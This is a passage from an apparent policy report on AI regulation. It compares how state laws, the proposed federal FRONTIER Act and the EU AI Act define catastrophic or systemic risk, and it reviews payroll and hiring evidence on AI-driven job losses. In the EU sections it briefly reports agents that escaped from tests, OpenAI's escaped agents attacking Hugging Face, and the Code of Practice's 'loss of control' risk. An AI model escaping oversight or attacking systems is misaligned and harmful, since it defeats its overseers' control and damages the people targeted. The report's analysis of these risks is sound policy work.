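Because the ceiling covers "catastrophic risks", the narrow definition also limits which state laws the bill preempts. If a state required frontier developers to publish an estimate of the jobs each new model would displace, the duty would appear to fall outside all three subjects, because job losses are not a catastrophic risk. A developer could still argue that the law obstructed Congress's purposes, an argument courts sometimes accept even when a statute doesn't mention the subject. But the state would have the better case based on the bill's text.

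A state that tried to widen the existing definition would have more trouble. If it deleted the words "arising from a single incident", the definition would cover the pensioners' losses, which are outside the federal one. But developers would look for that danger with much the same tests they use for unsupervised theft in general, and the bill bars states from demanding the results of tests "with respect to catastrophic risks". The incident-reporting subject is wider still, covering "safety or security incidents" involving any AI model. A state might therefore be allowed to make developers study the risk of mass fraud but not to make them report the fraud when it happened.

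On November 19, Trahan's office published a new section-by-section summary that turns the clause into what it calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would not. Her office had not released the text of the new version by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The likely effect of each version on a state that wanted to go further is as follows:

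| Version | State adds up losses from many separate frauds | State requires a study of job losses |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Probably barred for at least three years if developers must do it before release | Probably barred for at least three years if developers must do it before release |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Doubtful, because the tests overlap with those for catastrophic risk | Probably allowed |
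| November summary | Allowed if the state's law is otherwise at least as strict | Allowed |

Under a federal floor, it can be hard to tell whether a state law is weaker than the federal act. A state might cover more harms but give developers longer to report them. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would settle most cases, and the final text will have to say whether courts should do that or compare whole statutes.

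### After the November elections

H.R. 9925 is still in committee and lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

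Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that he had not signed on to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. As described so far, none of these changes would add a kind of harm to the definition.

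Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set minimum standards and let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A bill that bars stricter state rules therefore seems unlikely to pass the next House.

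A federal floor may still not become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats will have, and President Trump could veto a bill that passes. His administration has called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If Congress deadlocks, the three state laws stay as they are, and any state that wants a wider definition can pass one.

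### Why legislators copied the wording

Legislators usually give uniformity as the reason. In their summary of the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

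Uniformity is a better argument for common procedures than for a common list of harms. If two states require reports in incompatible formats or on different deadlines, a developer has to do the same work twice, whereas a state that adds a harm to the list requires one more assessment, which the developer can publish everywhere. The strongest objection is that the most demanding state would then in effect set the rules for the whole country, though voters in the other 49 had no part in choosing them.

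Copying SB 53's wording also let the governor expect little new opposition from industry. By the time New York's negotiators began negotiating, developers had already won their changes to SB 53, and at least one of them, Anthropic, had supported the bill. A wider definition would have reopened questions that California had settled over a summer of lobbying.

Legislators also prepared for a federal law. New York's office may let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard if that standard is at least as strict and is meant to "assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Illinois can go further and accept federal rules in place of its own on incident reports, risk and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These arrangements work much more smoothly if state and federal laws define "catastrophic risk" the same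 way, which gives a state some reason not to invent its own term.

It is less clear that any legislature copied California to survive preemption, since nobody involved seems to have given that as the reason. Hochul did have a reason to stay close to another state's existing law, because she reached her deal in December 2025, the same month that Trump's order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. If that was the plan, it worked badly against the bill as introduced, because Congress can most easily preempt state laws that resemble its own. A duty to study some other harm would have been harder to preempt.

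## The EU AI Act's systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", including harms that American AI laws leave out. The Act's definition of the term has no casualty or dollar threshold and no list of crimes. On paper, this requirement is closer than any American AI law to the analysis NEPA once required of federal agencies. In practice, much depends on one phrase in the definition and on a voluntary code that leaves many choices to developers.

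The duties also reach more models because they apply from 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS, again using Epoch AI's figures, counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026, in addition to the three above both. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can also designate a smaller model as subject to the duties.

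### What Article 3(65) covers

The definition is a single sentence, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and a risk has to meet four conditions to fall within it:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the EU's single market.
3. That impact comes either from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or "the society as a whole".
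4. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

The European definition could easily cover the hospital group's 60 fatal overdoses, which SB 53 probably leaves out. The overdoses are a harm to public health, and if hospitals across Europe had built their dosing software on the same model, the fault would affect all of them.

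The phrase "society as a whole" is vague, but recital 110 of the Act makes it somewhat more specific. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and effects on democratic processes and the circulation of information, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), which comments on an early draft of the code. None of these has to involve a weapon, a crime or a single incident.

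The first condition may exclude some risks that meet the third. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a risk that much weaker models also pose may not count. The swindler's agent has to speak convincingly and persist, and a model well behind the frontier might be able to do both. Its developer could argue that fraud against pensioners, though a serious problem, is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

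A harm could also drop out of the definition by becoming common as the technology spreads. Suppose that in one year only two models can run a telephone fraud without help, and three years later fifty can, including some that run on a laptop. There would be far more fraud by then, but it would be harder to call the risk specific to the most advanced models.

Hugging Face reads the phrase more broadly, arguing that a developer creates a systemic risk when it markets a model as good enough to summarize a person's history and help decide on unemployment benefits. Officials wouldn't give that job to a model they considered weak, so the harm from the model's mistakes depends on its capability, or at least on its reputation for capability. The Act's wording allows both readings, but the definition would cover most of the everyday harm AI does only under the broader one.

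### Four risks every signatory must assess

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as independent experts. Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

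Signatories must assess every covered model for four "specified" risks:

1. enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
3. enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

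The first three risks resemble SB 53's listed conduct, with fewer conditions. A cyberattack counts even if a criminal supervises each step, so the shipping company case, which California's definition does not cover, would be in scope. Manipulation has no American counterpart. The EU's Digital Services Act places related duties on large online platforms.

For each of these risks, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, though it writes the test of acceptability itself. SB 53 doesn't require a company to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

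### The search for other risks

The Code also commits signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. A developer first lists risks that could stem from its model, working from the five kinds of effect in the Act. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, "non-human welfare", economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It then analyses each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

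A developer's tests might show that its model scores job applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower than otherwise identical ones. The developer would put this risk on the first list, because non-discrimination is among the examples. It would then check the risk against three "essential" characteristics taken from the Act's definition, the first being that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could reasonably remove the risk because much simpler recruitment software has the same fault. Or it could adopt Hugging Face's reading and keep the risk, reasoning that employers rely on the model because it is so capable.

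If the developer keeps the risk, it must write scenarios, gather outside evidence, run tests, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. The Code is a little looser for such a risk than for the four specified risks, since the developer may use other criteria where measurable levels don't suit the subject.

The Code also lists six "contributing" characteristics to weigh. Two of them, speed and the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm, favour sudden disasters. The others, such as a wide reach or damage that is hard to reverse, fit gradual harms just as well. So, unlike the single-incident rule, the Code doesn't exclude a harm for being slow.

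Agencies also decided what to study during NEPA's scoping step, but they did so in public. Under the Code, a developer may choose public consultation as one of several research methods, but doesn't have to. The developer describes its search in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An applicant with a foreign-sounding name may never learn that the developer considered the risk and dropped it.

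### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the Code, in late 2024, listed six categories of systemic risk. Four of them became the four specified risks. The other two were discrimination at scale and the automated use of AI in research.

Automated AI research and discrimination both remain in the final text with a lower status. Automating AI research is now one of the model capabilities that developers treat as a possible source of risk. Non-discrimination is one of the examples for the open search for other risks, and "discriminatory bias" is listed among the model tendencies that might cause harm. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but doesn't have to assess it fully. Economic security and concentration of power were in neither the original six categories nor the final four. They have the same standing as discrimination, though EU competition law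 addresses some concentration of power.

The number of commitments for developers of models with systemic risk also fell, from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) to 10 in the final version. That doesn't by itself show that the duties shrank, since drafters can merge commitments.

In December 2024 Hugging Face complained that the draft's list favoured "remote and unlikely hazards" over the unintended harm that immature products would do as businesses widely adopted them. It suspected that the drafters had picked categories the largest developers were already willing to discuss, which would burden smaller companies and outside researchers. Hugging Face hosts openly shared models, so it had an interest in lighter duties for small developers, but its suspicion is plausible. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment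 between the Code and the companies' own frameworks.

Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". Nineteen months later, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, which weakened that part of its complaint. The rest of its argument doesn't depend on it, because loss of control can be a real risk without being the only one worth a compulsory assessment.

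Hugging Face's comments also contain the best argument for the Code's treatment of discrimination. Hugging Face thought the category was grounded in real harm but questioned how it related to anything measurable in a model, especially outside a particular use. Whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends on the employer, the job and the instructions as well as on the model. A developer can test whether a model helps with a pathogen much more easily than it can test for unfairness in every office that might use its product.

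Not everyone in the field saw discrimination as a poor fit. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, treated discrimination and bias as an area of systemic risk alongside weapons, critical infrastructure and democratic processes. In each area, 70% to 86% of the experts agreed that assessing risks before release would be effective. This is only expert opinion, but it suggests that specialists thought such assessments could be useful beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

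The AI Act covers discrimination separately, in its rules for "high-risk" systems used in recruitment, credit, insurance, education and public services. Those rules apply to particular products, which answers the objection about context. However, the EU postponed them in July 2026, and they will not apply to these uses until December 2, 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until then, people can rely on existing discrimination law after a model has treated them unfairly, but the advance check that lawmakers designed for such cases is not in force.

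### Serious incidents

The Act sets no minimum size for a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

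The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, and makes clear that harm to health can be mental. It also sets deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns of, or has good reason to suspect, its model's involvement. Applied to cases from SB 53, the results differ sharply:

| Event | Must the developer report it in California? | Must a signatory report it in the EU? |
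|---|---|---|
| An unattended model does $900 million of damage to a shipping company and hurts nobody | Probably not | Yes, within 5 days |
| A spy agency copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A fault in a model that sets drug doses kills 60 patients in one night | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days |
| Sixty people take their own lives over a year after conversations with a chatbot that contributed | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days for each death |
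| An agent takes $200,000 each from 10,000 firms with fake invoices | Only if a court treats the frauds as one incident | Yes, within 15 days, if the losses are serious harm to property |

California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion do not affect any of the outcomes under the European rules, which also have no equivalent to California's single-incident rule. Signatories may cover several similar incidents in one report, and they must mention patterns they find in monitoring, including data on near misses. A series of small frauds could therefore reach the AI Office as a pattern, although a single $3,000 loss may be too small to be a serious incident.

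The word "incident" still limits what must be reported. If a hundred firms use a model to hire fewer clerks, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has broken a law, so there is no incident to report. The same is true of a gradual change in what people believe.

### What developers disclose about other risks

Little public information exists on how developers have used the open search. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of an AI safety group's scorecard, compares the Code's identification step with the published frameworks of five American developers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's of May 2025 came out before the final Code, so neither company can have written its framework to fit the final wording. Meta published its framework four days after the Code came out and hasn't signed the Code. Only the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks,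 from August and September 2025 respectively, came late enough to reflect the final Code.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a sample framework for the Code, written for an imaginary developer. The sample addresses the four specified risks and commits the company to identify any additional systemic risks. A real company could copy that structure and still find no additional risks for any of its models. Its public framework would look the same whether or not it found any, because the reasoning for a particular model goes into the Model Report.

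Compliance is uneven even for risks that developers accept as serious. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The others are probably not doing careful work on economic security.

The signatories also meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, they discussed forecasts of future capabilities and scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Discussing manipulation was sensible because it is the newest of the four risks for most developers, though signatories already have to assess it.

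### What the Commission has asked for

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

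The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

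On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She has also said that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are a worry for the future, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

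These are reasonable priorities for a small team in a year when AI agents were breaking into companies. But they all fall within the four specified risks, and in these accounts the Commission takes no position on whether a developer may drop discrimination or concentration of power from its list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office's November briefing to the Act's advisory forum covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Until the Commission questions a developer's reasons for dropping a risk, the open search depends largely on trusting developers.

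Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and Article 3(63) does exclude models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. SB 53 is clearer, since it requires large developers to report on risks from their internal use of models even if no model has escaped. The Code also commits signatories to assess models during development, so on the official's reading they have promised more than the Act requires.

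### The European definition beside NEPA's

In some respects, the EU's definition of systemic risk is wider than NEPA's definition of effects. The Code lists public mental health among its examples and requires no physical change, so it could cover the kind of distress that the Three Mile Island ruling excluded from NEPA. Unlike NEPA, the AI Act binds private companies and lets the Commission restrict a dangerous model.

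NEPA was broader in other ways. Agencies had to compare alternatives and invite public comments, which the Code doesn't require of developers. They also had to consider the effects of ordinary projects, however simple the technology. The 1978 rules had no equivalent to the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The largest gap concerns cumulative effects. Suppose five lenders each screen applications with a different developer's model, and each model wrongly rejects 2% of sound applicants. If the models' errors are unrelated, practically nobody out of a million sound applicants is rejected by all five. If the models make the same errors, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, the same 20,000 people can't borrow from any of the lenders. Each developer's own tests would show a 2% error rate in both cases.

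Under NEPA's 1978 cumulative-impact rule, an agency approving the fifth of five models would have had to add its effects to those of the other four. The Code requires each developer to assess the risks "stemming from the model", which most naturally means the developer's own model. It also requires a judgement about "overall" systemic risk, but this covers only the risks from that one model.

Another rule in the Code works against adding up harm across models. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it is no riskier than one that has already been through the Code's process. The developer then has fewer duties to publish or to involve outside evaluators. Each new model might pass that comparison while the total harm grew.

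A developer who wanted to consider cumulative effects could find support in the Act and the Code. The Act's definition refers to the capabilities of "models" in the plural. The Code mentions interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, and risks that set off further risks. But the five lenders' models never interact, and the harm comes from their similarity. In 2024, Hugging Face proposed research closer to this case, on how failures in several AI systems could compound for particular groups.

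The AI Office is better placed than any developer to see such effects, because it receives every signatory's Model Reports. It could notice that five models reject the same people and warn their developers, who must consider relevant information from the office when they list possible risks. But the Code doesn't commit the office to making that comparison, and a developer that received the warning could still conclude that its own contribution was an error rate of 2%.

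## Job losses

Job losses from AI, like the rejection of a borrower by five lenders' models, are hard to trace to one model. A firm that hires fewer bookkeepers this year may have bought software built on three developers' models, and its sales may also have fallen. Economists don't yet agree on whether many people have lost jobs to AI. Their evidence matters to the law because a developer can assess in advance only effects that someone could foresee.

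### The payroll evidence

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and compared employment in each group, by age, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

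Across all ages, the study found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms it covered rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

By contrast, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists report this as a 19% gap, meaning that the exposed occupations employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if their number had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations. The gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a general decline in those occupations can't be the whole explanation.

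Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge from experience.

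The researchers call these findings descriptive, not proof that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the result. Young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the difference to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left a difference of 8 points, which could be due to chance.

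The education adjustment is hard to interpret, however. If AI is best at the things colleges teach, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. The exposed occupations were also already following a different trend before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, the same economists accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how far the results apply to the whole economy.

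### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs that AI can do are largely jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Researchers who study only AI exposure may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work. Employers might hire fewer beginners into remote jobs because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance.

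Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they examined AI and remote work separately, each appeared to cut junior workers' share of new hires by about five percentage points by 2025. This compares occupations two standard deviations apart, which for remote work is roughly the gap between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

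The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as its cause. The Harvard economist David Deming argues that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to the radio network OPB's report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The report also describes a New York Fed analysis that found AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger graduates.

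Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. When they added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the 18-point difference fell only to about 15. Their data also run to June 2026, whereas the hiring study stops in 2025, and the gap kept widening in between. But they measured the number of young people in a job, while the hiring study measured the share of new hires who are junior, so neither result refutes the other.

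Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's blog post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into routine pieces that software could then handle. If so, remote work came first, but AI would still be taking the jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on AI and the workforce, quotes the European Central Bank's conclusion that the evidence is not yet enough to attribute the pattern to either cause specifically.

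### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If AI were shutting recent college graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have jumped by now. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to look for a jump in June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for the effect to show.

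Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who had stopped looking for work but said they wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. When Fairlie and Wu compared occupations, they found some evidence linking higher unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

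This result is compatible with the payroll gap. If a graduate who would have become a junior analyst in 2022 takes a job in a shop instead, the household survey counts her as employed. The unemployment rate doesn't move, but the exposed occupations have one fewer young worker. *The Capability Transfer* reports New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% and underemployment at 42%. The underemployed include graduates like her, whose jobs don't normally need a degree. But the 42% figure doesn't show whether AI is the cause, since many graduates had such jobs long before ChatGPT.

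Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise also doesn't rule out a modest one, because a survey has to be large to detect a modest change in a small group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer payroll records partly for this reason. Still, Fairlie and Wu's finding makes it hard to argue that AI had caused mass unemployment among graduates by August 2026.

### What these studies can show about one model

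A developer could not use any of this research to predict how many jobs its next model will eliminate. The exposure scores are assigned to occupations, not to models, and the payroll records don't show whether an employer used any AI. If two developers released models in the same spring and accounting firms then hired fewer junior staff, the data would look the same whichever model the firms had bought.

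The Anthropic Economic Index is the nearest thing to evidence about one company's products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to separate AI that replaces work from AI that assists it. Anthropic sorts users' requests to Claude by the kind of job involved and by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the model. The index can't show what employers would have done without Claude, and many would presumably have bought a competitor's model.

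That last difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Suppose five interchangeable models together lead employers to cut 50,000 junior jobs. Each developer can truthfully say that if it had held its model back, customers would have used the other four and nearly all the jobs would still have been lost, so its own effect is close to zero. NEPA's old cumulative-impact rule addressed this gap between individual and combined effects for rivers, but no AI law has an equivalent.

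### Job losses under the AI laws

The state laws exclude job losses at three points, so widening the definition at only one of them would still leave job losses out. If employers hired 25,000 fewer graduates because of a single frontier model, and each of those graduates lost $50,000 in pay over a year, the total would be $1.25 billion, above the $1 billion threshold. But a salary never earned is very unlikely to count as property. Even if it did, selling accounting software does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or a model escaping control. The 25,000 decisions not to hire would also be spread over thousands of firms, so they would not count as a single incident.

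The duty to report doesn't apply either, because the model has worked as its customers intended. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, copies these three limits.

Under the EU AI Act, whether job losses are covered depends on what counts as a negative effect on "the society as a whole". Almost any reader would accept that description if AI put several million Europeans out of work within a few years. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a loss that falls mainly on one age group in some occupations while total employment rises, as in the American payroll data. A developer could say that this is a change within the labour market and not damage to society. The best reply is that firms that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experienced workers later. Lambert and Schindler make this point about junior hiring in general, whatever is causing the decline.

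The Act requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and a developer might also argue that this one isn't. The Stanford study's main exposure scores come from ratings of what language models could do in the time of GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is now far behind the frontier. If a model of that generation could already do much of a junior analyst's work, the newest model isn't what puts the analyst at risk. But the gap widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, while models were improving quickly, which is at least consistent with newer models doing more damage.

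The Code of Practice lists economic security among its examples of risks, so a signatory has to consider job losses before excluding them from its assessment. Europe therefore comes closer than the United States to requiring developers to assess job losses, but developers largely decide whether the requirement applies to them.

### Two lawsuits over military jobs

In the 1970s, when the armed forces were cutting civilian jobs, workers and local governments argued that NEPA's term "the human environment" included people's livelihoods, since these are part of their surroundings in the ordinary sense. On that reading, NEPA could be a model for a law that requires someone to study job losses.

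On November 22, 1974, the Secretary of Defense announced 111 closures and reorganizations at military bases. One of them would eliminate 18 military and 2,630 civilian jobs at an Army depot near Lexington, Kentucky. The Army wrote a short environmental assessment, decided that the plan would have no significant effect on the human environment, and didn't prepare an EIS. A private research institute studied the local economy and predicted minimal short-term unemployment. The plaintiffs included four of Kentucky's congressmen, two US senators, the local chamber of commerce and four of the depot's workers. They persuaded a trial judge to halt the plan until the Army had written an EIS.

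The Sixth Circuit reversed that order in *Breckinridge v. Rumsfeld* (1976), writing that "NEPA is not a national employment act." The judges accepted that NEPA goes beyond the physical environment in some respects, and noted that courts had required impact statements for a jail in Manhattan and for the abandonment of railway lines. But as they read the cases, courts had considered social and economic factors only when the project also had a primary effect on the physical environment.

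The opinion rests partly on the judges' description of the harm as short-term disruption, with no permanent commitment of a national resource, so a lawyer might have argued that permanent job losses were different. The Fifth Circuit's *Image of Greater San Antonio v. Brown* (1978) left much less room for that argument. The Air Force was discharging about 1,200 civilian workers at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas, after Congress ordered the Defense Department to cut 22,500 civilian jobs. The workers' side presented evidence of serious effects on the workers and on San Antonio. It presented no evidence of a significant effect on natural resources and argued that it didn't need any.

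The court disagreed and held that social and economic effects alone could not trigger an EIS. The judges decided this without asking how many people had lost their jobs or for how long.

One court had ruled the other way. The Air Force had also announced, on the same day as the Kentucky cuts, that it would move a communications unit of about 2,000 military and 850 civilian staff from a base near Kansas City to one near St. Louis. In *McDowell v. Schlesinger* (1975), a trial judge in the Western District of Missouri stopped the move until the Air Force had prepared an EIS. The Eighth Circuit heard a later challenge to the move in *Jackson County, Missouri v. Jones* (1978) and agreed that NEPA had applied, because the move would affect the "physical and economic environments of two major urban centers".

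The Kansas City decision is a weak precedent for counting job losses alone. The case involved physical effects, because moving thousands of people puts pressure on housing where they arrive. The Air Force had also not appealed the original order, and the Sixth Circuit declined to follow the trial judge's reasoning. Five years after the Kansas City decision, in the Three Mile Island case, the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a physical change.

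A law that copied NEPA word for word and applied it to AI developers would therefore not cover job losses either. A model's electricity use might be enough to require a study, but the study could describe the power stations in detail without mentioning the graduates who weren't hired. To cover job losses, Congress would have to add them to the definition of effects.

### Laws that bind employers

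The laws that do deal with jobs place duties on employers. Federal law requires most companies with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York's notice law is stricter, and since 2025 employers there have had to state on the official form whether automation, including AI, is a reason for the layoffs.

These notices would miss most of what the payroll study found. A firm that used to hire ten graduates a year and now hires six has laid nobody off, so it has nothing to declare. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department both the jobs they cut and the positions they decided not to fill because of AI. That would cover the four graduates no longer hired, if the firm admitted that AI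 was the reason. But the firm might not know, given that economists with millions of payroll records can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

California's September 2026 limits on firing people by AI alone address a different problem, which is who makes the decision. They protect a warehouse worker whom a scheduling program would otherwise dismiss automatically, but not a bookkeeper whose manager decides, after careful thought, that software can do her work.

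Some members of Congress would rather have the government do the research. The Jobs of the Future Act of 2023, for example, would have had the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation report on AI's effects on the workforce. Sorted by the three tests, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Who must act | Which test it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | Employers | Duty to report, for layoffs only |
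| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (bill) | Large employers and federal agencies | Duty to report, including unfilled positions |
| California's limits on AI-only firing | Employers | Later remedy, for the way an employer made the decision |
| Workforce-research bills | Federal agencies | Duty to assess, for AI as a whole and not for a model before its release |

The table's second column lists a model developer only as an employer of its own staff. No measure in the table would require the developer to look for effects on other employers' workers.

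Later remedies are also limited. Unemployment insurance generally depends on past earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually receives nothing. Discrimination law can help if the losses fall unequally, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are on average more exposed to AI than men. The workers at Kelly also argued discrimination. Mexican-Americans made up about 54% of the base's civilian workers and held 70.3% of the positions that the Air Force eliminated. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the workers because aircraft were flying fewer hours and the base needed less maintenance. Congress has since revised the legal test, but an employer can still defend itself by proving a business necessity, and software that does the work more cheaply will often seem to qualify.

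### Whether developers should have to assess job effects

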